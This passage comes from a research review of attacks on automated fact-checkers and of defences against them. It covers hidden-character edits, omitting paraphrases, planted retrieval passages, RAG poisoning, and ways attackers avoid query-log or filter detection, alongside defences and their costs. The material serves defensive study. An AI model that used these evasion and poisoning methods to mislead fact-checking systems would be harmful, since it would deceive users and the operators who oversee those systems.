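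The operator can also check the query log, which would show the repeated drafts that CAMOUFLAGE and the worst-case attacker in Leite et al. submit, unless the attacker spread them over several accounts. DECEIVE-AFC avoids leaving this trace by testing its drafts on a substitute system. None of these experiments included an operator who monitored the log, so they don't show how much monitoring would help.

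A sudden increase in undecided claims or refusals could alert an operator to some attacks, even if the operator noticed nothing odd about any single case. Hidden evidence and lookalike letters in claims mostly produce the verdict NOT ENOUGH INFO, and HiSS often refused to judge claims in leet spelling. An attack that exchanges "true" for "false" would not cause such an increase.

### Evidence that looks unchanged

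Invisible edits show most clearly that how detectable an attack is depends on who or what is checking. Abdelnabi and Fritz took theirs from *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021). Readers see a normal sentence, but a program can find a swapped character because computers store each character as a different number. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061, for example, and its Cyrillic lookalike is U+0430. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues offer a tool on their website that checks pasted text for such changes.

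Software can often undo the edits too. Text normalisation replaces lookalikes with the standard letters and removes invisible characters. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program turns the sentence into an image and reads the text from the same shapes a human reader sees. But *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes how an attacker could tamper with an OCR system in advance so that certain images make it insert invisible characters into its output.

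Neither people nor models notice lookalike characters consistently. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a paper on disguising an author's style, notes that most readers miss lookalike letters, though some fonts and programs make them visible. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models often recognise a lookalike and restore the original character, but that most of them failed to recognise one version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

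These edits can also affect real search engines. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual character encodings to manipulate results on Google and Bing. A fact-checker that relies on such a search may never receive the page that refutes a claim. A person who opens the page can still read the refutation, so the attack fails against an operator who consults the source directly, unless they also need the search engine to find it.

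### Evidence that reads naturally

Edits to the wording leave no strange characters. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested two attacks that replace words, and even the better one sometimes broke up sentences with commas or full stops to remove the important part. Paraphrases that omit a detail are much harder to fault. The sentence about Murda Beatz that leaves out his real name is fluent and true, so neither a grammar checker nor a fact-checker would flag it. The missing name is evidence of the attack, but only someone who knows the earlier version would look for it. Abdelnabi and Fritz chose paraphrasing partly because deleting the whole sentence might look suspicious.

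Planted passages give an observer more to check. In the *Soul Food* example, three planted sentences credited the film to Columbia Pictures, but one gave its release date as December 12, 2012, another as December 4, 2009, and the third as November 30, 2004. The genuine evidence dates the film to 1997. Each planted sentence might pass on its own, but the conflicting dates make them plainly unreliable when read together. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that software could help detect such attacks by extracting the details from each passage and checking whether they agree.

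That clue comes from GPT-2, which had no way to keep its invented details consistent. Fact2Fiction plans its false answers to be consistent, and He et al. found that its planted passages and genuine evidence overlapped substantially in perplexity. A filter for unnatural wording would therefore have trouble telling them apart.

The similarity of planted passages to one another is a better clue. He et al. applied a filter that groups the retrieved passages into two clusters by meaning and discards the tighter one. On DEFAME, it reduced the planted share of the retrieved text from 65.6% to 13.4% for the older attack, PoisonedRAG, but only from 64.8% to 46.2% for Fact2Fiction. Fact2Fiction plans its passages to answer different questions, so they resemble one another less. This planning makes the attack both more effective and harder to detect.

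A person might still notice that each Fact2Fiction passage begins with a likely search query, which is an unusual way to open a news report or an encyclopedia entry. Fact2Fiction did not test the passages on human readers.

### The record that edits leave

An attacker who edits evidence on Wikipedia leaves a public record, because each page's history shows what changed, when, and under which account or IP address. A moderator who compares versions can see that a paraphrase removed a name, even though the new sentence contains no error. An edit that swaps in lookalike letters may be easier to notice in the history than on the page, because the history marks a change where the text looks the same.

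Detection also depends on whether anyone looks in time. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus (2008) studied how often editors quickly corrected small inaccurate changes. Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found similar results, even though the site and its community had changed. Both tests were small and simple and used false statements, so they give little indication of how editors would respond to a true sentence with one fact missing.

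Abdelnabi and Fritz hypothesize that their least intrusive edits could escape moderation, but no experiment has tested this with a moderator. The doubt is therefore greatest for the attacks they describe as stealthiest. They also leave it to future work to measure whether their attacks mislead the people who use fact-checking systems.

An attacker who plants text on a new site gives up Wikipedia's credibility, but the page may have no public edit history. Reworded claims leave even less evidence, because the original wording may exist only on the attacker's computer. An investigator who suspects a claim then has no earlier version to compare it with.

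## Defences and what they cost

In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues listed 53 attacks on fact-checkers but found defences against only 13. These 13 were ten of the 38 claim-side attacks, two of the 13 evidence-side attacks, and one of the two that use specially written pairs of claims and evidence.

Even the count of 13 is generous. Three of the ten claim-side attacks count as addressed because of a method that, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, does not directly target them. They list a fourth, the multi-hop claims with dates from the FEVER 2.0 contest, as addressed in one place and unsolved in another. The repair by Hidey and colleagues left accuracy on those claims at 3%.

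The survey's list of defences omits Mamta and Cocarascu's retraining of BERT and the claim simplification that Bethany and colleagues proposed against their own attack. A brief literature search in early December 2026 found one later defence, a filter for planted evidence, but there may be others.

| Where it acts | Defence | Against reworded claims | Against tampered evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
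| Incoming text | Simplifying the claim | Undoes many successful rewrites | No help |
| Incoming text | Rejecting unpredictable wording | Misses fluent rewrites | Misses fluent passages |
| Training | Reducing reliance on the claim's wording | Small to moderate gains | May make matters worse |
| Training | Adding attacked claims to the training data | Helps with odd spelling, little tested beyond that | Not tested |
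| Retrieval | Searching in several steps | Finds more evidence, effect on verdicts unmeasured | No help by itself |
| Retrieval | Discarding passages that differ from the rest | No help | Helps if most passages are genuine |
| Sources | Consulting independent sources | Little help | Strong against hiding, weaker against planting |
| Sources | Cross-checking details | No help | Could expose careless planting, untested |

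### Simplifying the claim

CAMOUFLAGE's rewrites are longer and harder to read than the original claims, so Bethany and colleagues tried reversing the change. GPT-4o simplified each rewrite before the fact-checker saw it. Its instructions were to keep the exact meaning, remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers, and use plain, direct language. The results were:

| System | Success rate before | Success rate after | Relative reduction | Reading ease before → after |
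|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% | 39.9 → 52.9 |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% | 39.6 → 53.3 |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% | 43.5 → 55.7 |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% | 43.3 → 55.0 |

The original claims had an average reading ease of 64.4, so simplification restored a little over half of what the attack had taken away.

Some of the fall in success rates may come from variation in the system's verdicts rather than from the defence. A system that uses a language model and live search can give different verdicts on the same text. Bethany and colleagues applied the defence only to rewrites that had already fooled the system, and some of these might have failed on a second try even without simplification. The experiment did not retest the unsimplified rewrites to measure this.

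The instructions also conflict. CAMOUFLAGE often hedges claims with words such as "reportedly", and a simplifier that deletes the hedge restores something close to the original claim. The system then gives the correct verdict for the original claim, which may be wrong for the posted text. The same can happen with an honest writer's text. If the simplifier changes "The minister reportedly resigned" to "The minister resigned", it can turn a careful statement about an unconfirmed report into a false one.

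Bethany and colleagues did not measure how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims, where even a tiny loss could outweigh the benefit. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 claims sent to Perplexity are CAMOUFLAGE attacks. Perplexity would have judged about 86 of the originals correctly, and the attack would succeed on about 17 of those without simplification and about nine with it. The defence therefore prevents about eight errors. If it causes more than eight among the other 9,900 claims, it increases the total number of errors. An operator might still accept that increase if errors on the attacked claims did more harm.

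The closest evidence on ordinary claims comes from Wu, Ho and colleagues, who found that polishing by a language model did not significantly lower accuracy for most of their 11 models. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-VL 32B, whose F1 score fell from 0.805 to 0.771 when the language model rewrote claims to be more convincing. The language model was instructed to preserve meaning, but four researchers who compared 282 rewrites with the originals judged only 81.8% consistent with them, and they often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning. These results give only a rough idea of the risk, because none of the rewrites was a simplification and the evidence for the claims consisted of tables and figures.

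Bethany and colleagues also did not test an attacker who expects the defence. Such an attacker would not need to know how the defence works, because CAMOUFLAGE learns from the deployed system's verdicts. If that system simplifies claims first, the attack would keep the rewrites that survive simplification. Some kinds of rewrite probably would survive, because a simplifier cannot restore a name that a vague claim has left out and may fail to identify the person an indirect description refers to.

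### Training a verifier to rely less on wording

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence. The model labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Some phrases strongly predicted the label. For example, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were in refuted claims.

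Their remedy was to give more weight to claims that break such patterns. Each training claim gets a weight of 1 + α, where α is zero or more. The bias of a phrase towards a label is then

bias = (total weight of claims with the phrase and that label) ÷ (total weight of all claims with the phrase)

Suppose 100 claims contain "did not", of which 80 are refuted, ten are supported and ten are labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. If each of the last 20 gets a weight of 8, every label has a total weight of 80, and the phrase no longer helps predict the label. Real claims contain many phrases, so an algorithm chooses all the weights together to minimise each phrase's strongest bias while keeping the extra weights small. During training, the verifier's error on each claim counts 1 + α times, where α is the claim's extra weight. On FEVER, this lowered the figure for "did not" from 83% to 35%.

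To test the result, Schuster and colleagues built a set of pairs in which a claim's wording gives no clue to its label. They started with 239 FEVER claims and their evidence, and for each wrote a new claim and new evidence stating a contrary fact. For example, one original claim is that Telemundo is an English-language network, which the evidence refutes by describing it as Spanish-language. The new claim and evidence swap the two languages. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once.

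On the newly written pairs, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6% and that of ESIM, an older network, from 55.9% to 59.3%. On ordinary FEVER claims, BERT fell from 86.2% to 84.6% and ESIM from 80.8% to 76.0%, so ESIM lost more than it gained. Part of the drop on ordinary claims is specific to FEVER, because the ordinary test claims contain the same giveaway phrases as the training claims. A verifier that ignores those phrases loses an advantage it might not have on other data.

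### Subtracting the claim-only answer

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, corrected the verdict after training instead. Their method, CLEVER, trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone. The final score for each label is

score = (output with claim and evidence) − α × (output with claim only)

α controls how much of the claim-only model's output to subtract. In one of the paper's examples, the claim and the evidence both list states that allow the electric chair, but one list has Idaho where the other has Virginia, so the correct label is REFUTES. The first model, which takes the evidence as input, gave SUPPORTS 0.89 and REFUTES 0.11. The claim-only model gave 0.98 and 0.02. Subtracting the claim-only scores in full leaves −0.09 for SUPPORTS and +0.09 for REFUTES, which corrects the verdict.

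Subtraction can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. If the claim-only model rates a true claim 0.98 for SUPPORTS and the evidence model rates it 0.95, full subtraction leaves −0.03 for SUPPORTS and +0.03 for REFUTES, so the method rejects the claim. A smaller α reduces this risk but also removes less of the bias. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction can remove useful information when a claim has no obvious bias.

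They compared CLEVER with reweighting and with CrossAug, which adds negated claims and matching altered evidence to the training data. The adversarial claims come from the 2019 rule and synonym attacks by Thorne and colleagues:

| Training method for BERT | Symmetric pairs | Adversarial claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| CrossAug | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Reweighting | 73.4% | 64.5% |
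| CLEVER | 84.7% | 68.3% |

CLEVER's gain on adversarial claims was 6.4 points. The survey's figure of around ten points appears to be the relative improvement of 10.35%, misread as a difference in points. CrossAug's results show that a method can improve greatly on the symmetric pairs without becoming more resistant to attacks.

CLEVER also raised accuracy from 78.1% to 90.2% on a "hard" set of claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. This gain is weak evidence that the method works, because with only two labels, subtracting the claim-only model's wrong answer always moves the score towards the right one.

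Xu and colleagues do not report CLEVER's accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims, but a later test suggests that the method lowers it. In *Causal Walk* (2024), CLEVER scored 78.7% on ordinary claims and 59.9% on adversarial ones, while plain BERT scored 82.1% and 59.1%. This test used a different set-up, with up to 20 evidence sentences per claim, so the size of CLEVER's gain on adversarial claims remains uncertain. Defences need not reduce accuracy on ordinary claims. The debiasing step introduced in *Causal Walk*, which works on chains of evidence sentences, raised accuracy from 87.9% to 90.2% on ordinary claims and from 60.9% to 62.1% on adversarial ones. Even so, 62.1% was the best adversarial score among the nine systems tested.

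These methods may not work for large language models. A general-purpose model given only a claim can use facts about the subject learned in training, so subtracting its answer would remove that information along with the bias.

Training a verifier to rely on its evidence above all else protects it from misleading wording but could leave it more exposed to misleading evidence. To get every symmetric pair right, a verifier must mark the claim that Telemundo is an English-language network as supported when the evidence has been altered to match it. Abdelnabi and Fritz used almost the same altered sentence to plant support for that false claim. Neither team tested whether this training makes a verifier more vulnerable to such attacks.

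### Training on attacked claims

Adversarial training adds attacked claims to the training data with their correct labels, so that the verifier learns to give the same verdict before and after the attack. After this retraining, Mamta and Cocarascu's BERT lost far less accuracy under leet spelling.

Persuasive or heavily reworded claims are harder to use as training data because the original label is no longer correct for some of them. At the 9.8% error rate in Leite and colleagues' sample, 10,000 rewrites would add about 980 wrongly labelled examples. Many of these would train the verifier to give a definite verdict where the evidence supports none. Checking the labels by hand would avoid this but would be expensive.

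Ou and colleagues proposed fine-tuning language models on pairs of original and attacked claims, but did not try it. The December 2026 search found no measured result for adversarial training on a language-model fact-checker, though it was too brief to show that none exists. The closest success is the answer grader that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject empty answers, but those answers are a few fixed strings, which are much easier to train against than an attacker who can rephrase a claim in any number of ways.

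### Searching in several steps

A single search can miss the evidence needed to check a multi-hop claim. For example, searching for the words of the false claim "The 66th Primetime Emmy Awards was hosted by an Iraqi comedian born in 1973" may return pages about Iraqi comedians, but the system needs the page on Seth Meyers, the American who hosted the ceremony.

*Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (Aly and Vlachos, 2022) presents AdMIRaL, a retriever for such claims. It first finds the page on the ceremony and picks out the most relevant sentences. A language model then matches each part of the claim to the evidence and marks it as equivalent, contradicted or unrelated. "An Iraqi comedian" matches nothing yet, so the evidence is insufficient, and the retriever uses the sentence naming Meyers to find the next page. It stops once no part of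 the claim is marked as unrelated.

On the adversarial claims of Hidey and colleagues, the AdMIRaL retriever raised the share of needed pages among the top five results from 77% to 86%, and from 54% to 74% for claims that need two pages. The share also rose for ordinary claims, from 93% to 96%. AdMIRaL was slower than two other retrievers, taking 2.87 seconds per query on one multi-hop dataset compared with 1.94 and 0.69, but it needs far less memory than systems that store a numerical representation of every page.

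Aly and Vlachos measured retrieval, but better retrieval does not guarantee better verdicts. When Hidey and colleagues improved their search for multi-hop claims, their verdicts became less accurate. Aly and Vlachos also note that natural logic handles numbers and time ranges poorly, and these appeared in some of the contest's hardest claims.

The retriever offers no obvious protection against planted evidence. A planted page that repeats every part of the claim would satisfy the stopping rule, so the search could end before reaching a page that contradicts the claim.

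### Filtering the evidence

GLAD, a filter by Qazi and colleagues, appeared after the survey. It takes the 20 sentences a retriever ranks as most relevant and passes only ten to the verifier. Its score has two equally weighted parts. One measures how similar each sentence's embedding is to those of the other 19. The other groups the sentences by vocabulary and penalises any that are in a small group or far from the largest one.

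GLAD removed 70 to 86% of the planted sentences, compared with 57 to 78% for the embedding score alone. Discarding ten of 20 sentences at random would remove half the planted ones, so these rates are less impressive than they look. The vocabulary score was harmful by itself because it mostly removed genuine evidence. On the dataset with six degrees of truth, GLAD recovered 73 to 80% of the lost F1. Qazi and colleagues report almost no loss when the evidence was clean.

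Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the training evidence, so their results show that GLAD can protect a verifier during training, but not how well it would work against passages planted for a particular claim. GLAD relies on genuine evidence forming the main group. In the Fact2Fiction experiments, planted passages made up nearly two thirds of what DEFAME retrieved, and a filter of this kind might then discard the genuine evidence as the exception. The clustering filter that He and colleagues tested relies on the opposite assumption, that the most similar passages are the suspicious ones. An operator would have to know roughly how much of the evidence was false to choose between the two filters.

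### Independent sources and conflicting details

Extra sources defeat attacks that hide evidence, because the system can find the same fact elsewhere. Planted text works even when genuine evidence is present, so extra sources help against it only if the verifier weighs them against one another.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of tampering with each of three independent sources. The chance of hiding a fact in all three is 0.1% (0.1³). A verifier that accepts any supporting passage is at risk if the attacker plants a falsehood in at least one source, which has a 27.1% chance (1 − 0.9³). A verifier that follows the majority is at risk only if the attacker plants it in at least two, which has a 2.8% chance. These figures assume that the sources are independent, so ten websites that copy the same Wikipedia article, or eight pages by the same attacker, should count as one source.

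Requiring sources to agree also leaves more true claims undecided, because early in a news story there may be only one reliable report. The rule does little against claim-side attacks, since a claim that misleads the verifier about one source can mislead it about the others.

Training can help a verifier detect when evidence is missing a necessary detail. Liu and colleagues cite a method that improved this detection by up to 16.83 F1 points. Such training makes the verifier less likely to guess, but it then answers NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is usually what an attacker who hides evidence wants. The system would have to respond to that answer by searching again.

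Cross-checking details, as Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest, could catch planted passages that contradict one another. It would be weaker against Fact2Fiction's passages, which are consistent, unless the software also compared them with outside sources. Honest reports often conflict too, for instance over casualty numbers in the first hours after a disaster, so a strict check would reject some genuine evidence. Ou and colleagues propose checking a system's search queries and the credibility of what it retrieves. None of these researchers has measured how many attacks such checks would stop or how much good evidence they would discard.
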